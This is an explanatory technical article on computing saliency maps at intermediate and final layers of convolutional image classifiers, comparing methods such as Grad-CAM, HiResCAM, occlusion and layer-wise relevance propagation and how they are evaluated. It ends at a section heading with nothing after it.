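# Saliency maps from intermediate layers of convolutional image classifiers and what their highlighted regions reveal

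## Convolutional classifiers and saliency maps

A convolutional neural network sweeps small filters over an image, then sweeps more filters over the results. Training on labeled examples determines the filters. When used as a classifier, the network outputs one number for each class it was trained on ("boat", "horse", "sofa"), and the class with the highest number is its answer. The network computes this answer from the pixels using millions of weights, hardly any of which have an obvious meaning individually.

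A saliency map gives each position in an image a value meant to show how much that position contributed to a classifier's answer. Software usually displays these values as a colored overlay, with higher values appearing brighter. There are many ways to compute such a map, and two correctly computed maps of the same image and network can highlight different areas, often because they refer to different depths of the network.

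### From pixels to class scores

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a family of networks that includes VGG-16, which is simple enough to follow by hand. Its input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter covers a square of 3 by 3 pixels in all three channels, multiplies the values there by its weights and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, it is set to zero, a step called ReLU. Applying one filter at every position produces a feature map, a new grid of 224 by 224 numbers whose positions are called cells. The 64 feature maps are the first layer's channels, and each filter in the second layer takes all 64 as input.

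After two such layers, max-pooling divides each feature map into squares of 2 by 2 cells and keeps only the largest value in each, which reduces the grid to 112 by 112. VGG-16 has five of these blocks, each with two or three convolutional layers before the pooling, and the number of channels grows from 64 to 512 across them.

For convenience, we can treat such a group of layers as one unit, a module. In VGG, the natural module is the block of convolutions between two pooling layers. Inception networks consist largely of modules, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes as running filters of several widths side by side on the same input and joining the outputs. A ResNet has stages made of residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of a few convolutions.

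The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 outputs 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which the fifth pooling layer reduces to 7 by 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The last of them outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Many later networks dropped most of the fully connected part. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing it with global average pooling, which averages each feature map in the last layer and passes on the list of averages. Its last layer had one feature map per class, and the averages went directly into the softmax. ResNets and Inception networks put a single fully connected layer between the averages and the softmax. Averaging discards position, because a strong response gives the same average wherever it occurs in the feature map.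 So the class scores contain no coordinates, and finding where the evidence was requires going back to the feature maps or the pixels.

### Grid size and receptive field

Pooling shrinks the grids and makes each cell depend on more of the image. Neighboring cells are one pixel apart before any pooling, two pixels apart after one pooling, and four after two, so a filter three cells wide covers more of the image after each pooling. The area of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field.

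Its width follows from simple arithmetic. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a closed formula, which amounts to the following rule when one goes through the network layer by layer:

new size = old size + (kernel width − 1) × product of earlier strides

The kernel width is the side of the filter or pooling window, and the stride is the number of cells it moves at each step. VGG-16 has convolutions of width 3 and stride 1, and poolings of width 2 and stride 2. A pixel has size 1. The first convolution gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the second 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the pooling 5 + 1 × 1 = 6. From here on the product of earlier strides is 2, so the next two convolutions add 4 pixels each and bring the field to 14. Carried through to the end, the rule gives these values at the last convolution of each block:

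| VGG-16 block | Channels | Grid | Distance between cells (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |

The fifth pooling layer would add another 16 pixels to the receptive field, making it 212 pixels wide, and double the distance between neighboring receptive fields to 32 pixels. These are the values Araujo and colleagues list for the network.

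The last row is important for reading saliency maps. To lay a 14 by 14 map over a photograph, software enlarges (upsamples) it, usually by bilinear interpolation. Each cell then covers roughly a 16 by 16 patch of the picture. But the value in that cell can depend on an area of 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times as large, and the receptive fields of two adjacent cells share 180 of their 196 columns. A bright patch on the enlarged map shows where a cell sits in the grid, but the cell may have responded to pixels well outside that patch. The mismatch is greater at the edges of the image. The field of the top left cell, for example, extends 90 pixels beyond the image on two sides, into the zeros that the network adds as padding.

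Pixels near the center of a cell's receptive field have more paths through the network to the cell than pixels at the rim, so they have more influence on its value. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off roughly like a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. This makes it more reasonable to draw a cell's value at the center of its field. However, theoretical fields have grown since VGG. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, both larger than the images these networks normally take in. A cell anywhere in the last layer's grid of such a network can therefore, in principle, respond to any part of the image.

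### The gradient saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave what is still the simplest recipe for a saliency map. They began with a classifier that is far too simple to be useful, one whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. The class score S of a real network is a complicated function of the image I, but close to one particular image a weighted sum approximates it (this is a first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights in that sum are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels. A color pixel has three of them, one per channel c, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

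M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, delivers all these derivatives in a single pass from the score back to the pixels.

The recipe uses the class score S rather than the softmax probability P, which can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using the score in a related technique, which generates an image with the highest possible score. The same problem affects derivatives. The derivative of P is P times the difference between the derivative of S and the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all the class scores, so every other class affects a map of the probability. As P approaches one, this difference approaches zero, and the map fades even though the classifier is most certain there.

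A derivative measures only how fast the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly and all the others stayed the same. It does not capture several things one might want to know.

In the weighted sum, a pixel contributes its weight times its value to the score. A pixel with value zero contributes nothing, however large its derivative, so the derivative does not measure a pixel's contribution. For this reason, *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for Captum, a software library for such methods, lists the derivative and the contribution as separate methods, "Saliency" and "Input X Gradient".

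The derivative also does not measure the effect of removing a feature. Suppose a score rises with the strength x of some feature until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although removing the feature would eliminate the whole score. Max-pooling has a similar effect on a small scale, because the derivative passes only to the largest of the four cells, even if another is almost as large. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a brighter pixel would have raised or lowered the score.

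Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object. This was a reasonable empirical guess, but it does not follow from the mathematics. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where their error was 46.4%. The winner, which had been trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%.

### Two choices behind every map

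Any saliency method requires choosing which number to explain and where to record importance. The number can be a class score or the activation of a module inside the network, and importance can be recorded at the pixels or at the cells of a module. For example, the derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel explains the class score and records importance at the pixels.

Captum divides its methods into three groups. Primary attribution attributes the output to the input, layer attribution attributes the output to the units of a chosen layer, and neuron attribution attributes the activation of one hidden unit to the input. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) describe choosing where to compute a map as cutting the network at that point. They treat everything before the cut as preprocessing, so the map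 explains only the part after it, as if the feature maps at the cut were the input image.

| Number explained | Importance recorded on | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | Pixels | Input-level map |
| Class score | Cells of a module before the last convolutional layer | Intermediate-layer map |
| Class score | Cells of the last convolutional layer | Final-layer map |
| Activation of a module | Pixels | Neuron attribution, in Captum's terms |

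An input-level saliency map has to account for the whole network, while a final-layer map, which the popular method Grad-CAM usually produces, accounts for only the few layers that follow. These are one pooling layer and three fully connected layers in VGG-16, and an averaging step and one fully connected layer in a ResNet. Rao and colleagues call this a significantly easier task, and they point out that one would expect deeper layers to localize better anyway, since their cells respond to higher-level features. So if one method produces a tidy final-layer map and another produces a speckled input-level map, the difference does not prove that the first method is better. An intermediate-layer map falls between the two, with a finer grid than a final-layer map and more of the network to explain.

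The phrase "a saliency map after module 4" could mean any of these, and the literature uses it loosely. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) computes maps at hidden layers in the table's sense, on the layer's own grid. *Design of Kernels in Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2015) also describes a saliency map extracted at a layer, but its map has the size of the image. The method selects the units of that layer that give the highest class score and traces the score back through them to the pixels. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the maps lie on the cells of a layer, but their values measure how well the influence of a training image lines up with that of a test image, rather than a class score. A plain picture of a module's activations, which Captum also lists under layer attribution, involves no class. It shows that the module responded to something,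 but the later layers may not have used the response.

### Localization and faithfulness

A saliency map can be judged on localization or faithfulness. Localization is how well its bright area matches an object, a bounding box or an expert's outline. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. The two are easy to confuse because a map that highlights the object looks right.

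A classifier can recognize boats by the water around them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, a kind of classifier used before neural networks became dominant. It tested both on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, and measured how much of the relevance in their maps fell outside the object's bounding box. For the Fisher vector model, boats and airplanes were among the classes with the most relevance outside the box, on water and sky. The neural network relied less on context in general. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adds the example of a shipwreck on dry land. The outline of the wreck still served as evidence for "boat" in the neural network, whereas the Fisher vector model classified the picture as "aeroplane".

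Neural networks can have the same problem, however. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, trained a VGG network on Pascal VOC and found that its maps highlighted the sea instead of the boats. To test the network, they collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats from the internet. The network had been right on 83% of ordinary validation images, but it recognized only 42% of the boats without water and reported a boat in 70% of the pictures of water alone. The test was small, but the gap is wide and confirms what the maps had suggested, that the network relied on water to recognize boats.

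Those maps localized poorly but, as far as this test can show, were faithful to the network. A map of the same network that neatly highlighted the hull would have scored well against a bounding box and misled readers about what the network used. More generally, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a map can overlap perfectly with the annotated object and still be unfaithful if the model relies on something outside the box. Rao and colleagues also object to bounding boxes as a test because they assume that the network uses only what is inside them. A low localization score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong about the network or that the network is using the water.

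One way to try to remove the ambiguity is to train the maps to highlight the object, and sometimes the network then seems to rely on the object too. When Li and colleagues added a training term that compared the maps with 78 hand-drawn outlines of boats, accuracy rose to 84% both on boats without water and on water without boats. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, had a less clear result with a ResNet-50 that distinguishes three types of brain tumor on MRI slices. Their extra training term used no outlines and only rewarded maps that moved with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The brightest pixel then fell inside the tumor in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the tumor's share of the map's total brightness rose from 11% to 18%. To test faithfulness, they removed or restored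 parts of the image in order of their brightness on the map and recorded the classifier's output. One measure improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), a second got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and a third stayed at 0.57. This was one dataset with one random seed, and the faithfulness measures depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Still, the maps had clearly moved toward the tumors, with no consistent sign that they reflected the classifier's behavior any better.

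## Computing a map at an intermediate module

To compute a map at a module, one splits the network there and treats the module's activations as if they were the image. Rao and colleagues write the split as two functions, one applied after the other:

S = f_explain(f_pre(I))

Here the layers up to and including the chosen module, f_pre, turn the image I into the module's activations A. The remaining layers, f_explain, turn A into the class score S. If the split comes after the last convolution of VGG-16's fourth block, for example, A consists of 512 feature maps of 28 by 28 cells, about 400,000 activations. The saliency method assigns each activation a saliency value, sums these values over the channels at each cell, and enlarges the 28 by 28 grid of sums to the size of the image.

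Every path from the image to the score has to pass through A. In VGG, this is true of any layer. In an Inception module, the split belongs after the branches join, because a map computed on one branch would leave out whatever reaches the score through the others. In a ResNet, the split belongs after the addition at the end of a residual block, because the block's input also bypasses the convolutions inside it.

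Most of the methods below use the derivative of the class score with respect to each activation. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k at cell (i, j), let Z be the number of cells in a feature map, and let

G_k(i, j) = ∂S / ∂A_k(i, j)

The backpropagation pass that computes them can stop as soon as it reaches the module.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which needs no derivatives. It requires a network in which the last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling and one linear layer. If w_k is the weight that connects channel k to the class, and we ignore the constant term, the class score is

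S = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

This contains only sums and products, so we can add up the channels first and the cells afterwards:

S = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets has one value per cell, and this is the map:

CAM(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

The class score is the average of the map's values over all cells, so a cell with twice the value of another contributed twice as much to the score.

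CAM cannot be computed at an earlier module, since no single weight connects a channel there to a class. Zhou and colleagues wanted a finer grid than the 7 by 7 cells at the end of GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. They removed the layers after an intermediate module where the grid still has 14 by 14 cells, attached a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the resulting network further. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.2% of images, up from 11.3% before the change. The new map describes this shortened network rather than the original.

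Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the linear layer with derivatives, which exist for any network and any layer. The procedure starts from a derivative of 1 for the chosen class score and 0 for all others, propagates this back to the feature maps, and averages the result over each channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij G_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

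The ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only evidence for the chosen class, and cells with negative sums probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and localized it less well. They normally used the last convolutional layer, which they expected to offer the best compromise between recognizing whole object parts and preserving their positions. Maps from earlier layers distinguished less well between classes.

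### Multiplying cell by cell

Instead of averaging the derivatives, one can multiply each activation by its own derivative. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed this as HiResCAM:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σ_k G_k(i, j) A_k(i, j)

A ReLU usually follows for display. Apart from this ReLU, HiResCAM is the same as activation times gradient, and at the pixels it is the method Captum calls "Input X Gradient". Rao and colleagues mention another name for it at the last layer, DetGrad-CAM.

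If we multiply all activations at one cell by a common factor and lower that factor from 1, the score initially falls at a rate equal to HiResCAM's value at that cell before any ReLU.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to produce usable class maps at several depths, because the grid of the last layer locates objects only coarsely. Layer-CAM also multiplies cell by cell, but it sets negative derivatives to zero first:

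Layer-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(G_k(i, j)) A_k(i, j) )

This change affects which cells are highlighted. Take a cell where two channels have activations 2 and 3 and derivatives 1 and −1. HiResCAM gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the cell is not highlighted. Layer-CAM discards the second channel and gives 2. It therefore highlights cells that contain some evidence for the class, even if the evidence against the class is stronger.

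The Grad-CAM map also depends on whether the split comes before or after the module's own ReLU. If a cell's activation is negative before the ReLU, its derivative there is zero. After the ReLU, the same cell has an activation of zero and often a nonzero derivative. The product of activation and derivative is zero either way, so the HiResCAM map does not change. But the channel's average derivative does change, which changes the whole Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues used the activations after the ReLU.

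### Why the methods agree at the last layer

Suppose the chosen layer feeds global average pooling and one linear layer, as CAM requires. If one activation in channel k rises by a small amount, the average of the channel rises by 1/Z of this amount, and the score by w_k/Z of it. The derivative is therefore

G_k(i, j) = w_k / Z

It is the same in every cell of the channel, and it does not even depend on the image. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM's weight α_k is also w_k/Z. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that the methods coincide:

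Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) = Σ_k G_k(i, j) A_k(i, j) = CAM(i, j) / Z

Rescaling the map for display removes the factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM and CAM then differ only in how they treat negative cells. Grad-CAM sets them to zero, while CAM as defined above keeps them. Layer-CAM differs more because it drops every channel with a negative weight before summing the channels.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. At the last layer of such a network, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give equivalent maps, so experiments that compare them there can only confirm the algebra. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which applies image classifiers to malware converted to images, reports strikingly similar Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and predicts larger differences at intermediate layers.

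### What averaging loses at earlier modules

At an earlier module, the derivative passes back through further convolutions, ReLUs and poolings. A ReLU blocks it wherever the input was negative, and max-pooling sends it only to the largest of four cells. As a result, two cells of the same channel can have the same activation but very different derivatives.

A module with one channel and four cells is enough to show the consequence:

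| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Derivative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average derivative is 1/4. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this average and gives 1 at both the top left and the bottom right, so both corners appear equally bright on the map. But a small change in the bottom right cell has no effect on the score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, which leaves the bottom right corner dark. If the bottom right derivative were −1 instead of 0, the average would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank, although the score would depend on both corners.

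Grad-CAM can scale each channel's feature map or reverse its sign, but it cannot change the pattern within it. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) points out that many successors of Grad-CAM share this limitation because they too use one weight per channel. Ablation-CAM, for example, computes the weight without derivatives, by setting a whole feature map to zero and measuring the relative drop in the score. If the score in our example is simply the top left activation, it drops from 4 to 0, the weight is 1, and the map is 4, 0, 0, 4. The weight is a good measure of how much the channel matters, but it does not show where in the channel the score came from. In an experiment from the same paper, Grad-CAM highlighted objects at the bottom of images even though the network had been trained with no way to use that region.

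Draelos and Carin measured the effect in networks where each cell's true contribution to the score is known. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that the last feature maps fed one linear layer directly, without average pooling. The score is then the sum of all activations, each multiplied by its own weight, plus a constant. HiResCAM computes exactly the terms of this sum, so its distance from the true contributions is zero by construction. Grad-CAM first averages the weights within each channel. On photographs from Pascal VOC, its mean distance from the true contributions in the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. Draelos and Carin also give examples from chest scans in which the network had based a lung finding on the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

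The less accurate Grad-CAM maps looked better, though. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet and mostly judged the Grad-CAM version to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM one in 14%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet). Averaging spreads brightness over everything a channel responds to, which often includes more of the object than the network used.

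HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to intermediate modules. The proof covers only the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single linear layer, so it also excludes VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for arbitrary layers.

As with pixels, a zero derivative at a cell does not mean that removing the cell would have no effect. In our example, call the top left activation a and the bottom right activation d. The table is correct if the score is S = a. But it is equally correct if the score is

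S = a + min(d, 3)

which a network can compute with a ReLU and a constant, as a + 3 − ReLU(3 − d). At d = 4, the second term has leveled off and its derivative is zero. Yet setting d to zero would lower the score from 7 to 4. The activations and derivatives are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only these numbers can tell whether the bottom right cell matters.

Rao and colleagues note that in a piecewise linear network, such as one built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the products of activation and derivative add up to the class score minus the part that comes from constants (biases). Here the products add up to 4 and the score is 7. The remaining 3 comes from the constant, and the map does not assign it to any cell.

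Derivatives also become noisier as they pass back through more layers, an effect known as shattered gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) plotted Grad-CAM's channel weights for a photograph of a tench. At the last stage a few channels stood out, but one stage earlier the weights were noisy and much more even, and the channels with the highest weights no longer responded to the fish. So at earlier modules, Grad-CAM may also give the highest weights to the wrong channels.

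### Occluding cells

The question that derivatives left open, whether the bottom right cell matters, has a direct test. One sets the cell to zero in all channels, runs the rest of the network, and records how far the score falls:

Occlusion(i, j) = S(A) − S(A with cell (i, j) set to zero)

For S = a + min(d, 3), this gives 4 at the top left and 3 at the bottom right. When the layer is followed by average pooling and one linear layer, removing a cell lowers the score by exactly Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) / Z, so occlusion agrees with HiResCAM in this case too.

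Occlusion requires one run for each position. Rao and colleagues reduced the number of runs by occluding squares of 5 by 5 cells and moving them two cells at a time. On a 28 by 28 grid, this takes 144 runs, although each covers only the layers after the module.

The size of the square affects the resulting map as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the score is the larger of two activations, both equal to 4. Removing either one leaves the score at 4, so occluding single cells assigns zero importance to both, and only a square that covers both lowers the score. Neighboring cells in a real network are often redundant in this way, since their receptive fields overlap. But a large square blurs the map. Rao and colleagues found that on coarser grids, where the square covers a larger share of the map, it spilled over more into neighboring areas.

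Occluding cells differs from covering part of the photograph. A gray patch adds a new object with its own edges, while a zero after a ReLU is an ordinary value that means "no response". But the pixels behind the occluded cells are still there, and cells just outside the square may have responded to them. The test therefore measures how much the later layers depend on the module's response at that position, which can be less than how much they depend on what was in the picture.

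### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on. The total stays the same at every layer. In the basic rule, each unit q divides its relevance R_q among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input p has activation a_p and its connection to q has weight w_pq, then

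z_pq = a_p × w_pq

R_p = Σ_q ( z_pq / Σ_r z_rq ) × R_q

The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs r of unit q. To compute an intermediate-layer map, one stops propagating the relevance at the module and sums it over the channels at each cell.

Draelos and Carin cite a proof that a version of LRP equals the input times a modified derivative, which replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs. So in a ReLU network without constants, the basic rule reproduces activation times gradient, including its noise.

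Its weakness is the denominator. If a unit has one input that contributes 5 and another that contributes −4.9, the denominator is 0.1. To pass on a relevance of 1, the rule gives 50 to the first input and −49 to the second. Several modified rules avoid such extremes, with these results for the same unit:

| Rule | To the input contributing 5 | To the input contributing −4.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
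| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | 14.3 | −14 | 0.3 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator. As *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) explains, this absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other, so the total relevance shrinks. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing. The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The last rule in the table, often written z⁺, ignores negative contributions. It is the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows.

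The choice among these rules is largely empirical. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early network with few layers, whereas the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Rao and colleagues mainly used the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and the positive-only rule for convolutions. They used a separate rule for the first convolution, which an intermediate-layer map never reaches. Their maps localized well at every depth, but the results depended heavily on the rules and their settings. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) still names this dependence as the main drawback, because users have to adjust the settings or mix the rules for each dataset.

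Keeping the total relevance constant does not ensure that it is divided correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that under some rules an input with no influence on the output can receive relevance. Two networks that compute the same function can also produce different maps. For example, a batch normalization layer, which rescales the activations of each channel, can be kept separate or merged into the adjacent convolution. The class scores are the same either way, but the relevance can differ. Rao and colleagues merged the batch normalization layers into the convolutions.

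Lee and colleagues' Relevance-CAM combines LRP with Grad-CAM. It propagates relevance back to the module with the positive-only rule, sums each channel's relevance over all cells, and uses the total in place of α_k as the channel's weight. The positive-only rule responds only weakly to the choice of class when an image contains several objects, so the method starts with the score S for the chosen class and −S/(N − 1) for each of the other N − 1 classes. In the tench photograph, the resulting weights picked out a few channels at the earlier stage as well, and those channels did respond to the fish. Relevance-CAM therefore helps select channels, but it still gives each channel a single weight. In the 2 by 2 example with S = a, the relevance is 4, 0, 0, 0, the weight is 4, and the map is 16, 0, 0, 16, so the bottom right corner is still as bright as the top left.

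### Maps of a module's own response

All the methods so far identify which cells of a module mattered to a class score. A map can instead show what the module itself responded to, and where, which requires neither a class score nor any part of the network after the module.

In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a deconvolutional network to show the pattern in an image behind a single activation in a chosen layer. They set all other activations in that layer to zero and ran the preceding layers in reverse. At a max-pooling layer, the reverse step puts each value back in the cell where the maximum had been. At a ReLU, it sets negative values to zero, and at a convolution, it applies the same filters transposed. The result is a picture the same size as the image.

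These are the steps of ordinary backpropagation, except at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks a value if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network blocks it if the value itself is negative, whatever the input was. A later variant, guided backpropagation, blocks it if either is negative.

The pictures are sharp and often show recognizable details, such as an eye or a set of stripes. Draelos and Carin cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that both the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image because of how they treat ReLUs and max-pooling. Some of the detail therefore comes from the photograph and is not evidence of what the unit responds to. Selvaraju and colleagues report that pictures computed from class scores, instead of a single activation, are nearly identical for different classes.

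To see where a module responded, the simplest way is to add up its activations at each cell:

Sum(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j)

Channels with large values dominate the sum. Eigen-CAM, a method by Muhammad and Yeasin, looks for a shared pattern instead. It arranges the activations in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel and computes the table's first singular vector v, the single set of channel weights that captures as much of the activity as possible. The map is then

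Eigen-CAM(i, j) = Σ_k v_k A_k(i, j)

Eigen-CAM computes its weights from the activations alone, so its map is the same for the dog and the cat in a photograph. In this it differs from Grad-CAM, despite the similar formula, and from what the name "CAM" (class activation map) suggests. If a single object fills most of the image, the strongest pattern will often lie on it, and the map will look like an explanation of the class. In the 2 by 2 example, both the sum and Eigen-CAM highlight the two active corners equally, and would do so even if the later layers used neither corner.

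*Design of Kernels in Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Sun, Ozay and Okatani, 2015) also traces individual units back to the image, but chooses them by class score. For each unit in a layer, the method keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and runs the rest of the network to get the score that unit produces alone. It takes the highest-scoring units (40 at the last pooling layer in the paper's examples), propagates each score back to the pixels, and adds up the absolute values. The merged receptive fields of these units form the region of interest.

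Keeping only one unit and removing only one unit can rank units differently. Suppose two activations both equal 4. If the score is the larger of the two, either unit produces the full score alone, and removing one has no effect. If the score is the smaller of the two, neither unit produces any score alone, and removing either one reduces the score to zero. Sun and colleagues' method finds units of the first kind but misses those of the second, which matter only in combination with others. Occluding single cells finds the second kind but misses the first. Both tests produce the same ranking only when the contributions add up, as they do between the last convolutional layer and the class score of a ResNet.

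## How maps change from early modules to the last layer

As the split moves from the pixels toward the class score, the saliency map's grid becomes coarser and the map explains less of the network. Both changes follow from the architecture. The map also depends more on the chosen class and is usually less noisy, but only experiments can show how these two properties change.

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the class "tiger cat" at successive convolutional layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, which has five such layers. The maps usually looked best at the deepest layer and located the cat less and less well at shallower ones. They attribute this to the small receptive fields of shallow cells, which respond to local features that matter only to the next layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most adjacent layers and more where the dimensions of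 the feature maps changed. They judged these differences by eye. Measuring them requires images in which the probable location of the evidence for a class is known.

### The Grid Pointing Game

Rao and colleagues built such images by joining four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid of 448 by 448 pixels. This test, the Grid Pointing Game, comes from earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. One computes a map for each of the four classes and enlarges it to the size of the image. The localization score is then the share of the map's positive values that lies in the right photograph:

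L = (sum of positive values in the photograph of the class) / (sum of positive values in the whole image)

If the positive values in the four photographs add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first photograph shows the class, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, a uniform map scores 0.25, and a map with no positive values scores 0.

The score measures class specificity as well as position. A method that ignores the chosen class produces the same map for all four classes, so its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, however sharply the map picks out one of the photographs. Eigen-CAM computes its weights from the activations alone, so it could not average more than 0.25.

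The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the network had classified each one individually with at least 99% confidence. Rao and colleagues made 500 grids, which gave 2,000 maps per method. The test does not need bounding boxes, and it does not penalize a network for using context. If a network recognizes a boat by the water around it, highlighting the water counts as correct because it is in the same photograph as the boat.

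A network's score for a class may depend partly on a neighboring photograph, and the test cannot rule this out. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where features of one dog influenced the class score of the other. A faithful map would highlight both dogs and score lower on the test as a result.

They applied each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For two of the networks, the splits compare as follows (leaving out convolutions on shortcuts):

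| Network | Position of the split | Grid | Convolutions left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Pixels | 448 × 448 | 16 |
| VGG-19 | After the 9th convolution | 56 × 56 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | After the 16th convolution | 28 × 28 | 0 |
| ResNet-152 | Pixels | 448 × 448 | 151 |
| ResNet-152 | After the second stage of residual blocks | 56 × 56 | 117 |
| ResNet-152 | After the last stage | 14 × 14 | 0 |

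The grids at the middle layer are the same size, but more than three quarters of the ResNet's convolutions come after that layer. Rao and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores over the whole depth of seven networks from the mid-2010s: VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), covered only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 and did not include LRP.

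### Scores from the pixels to the last layer

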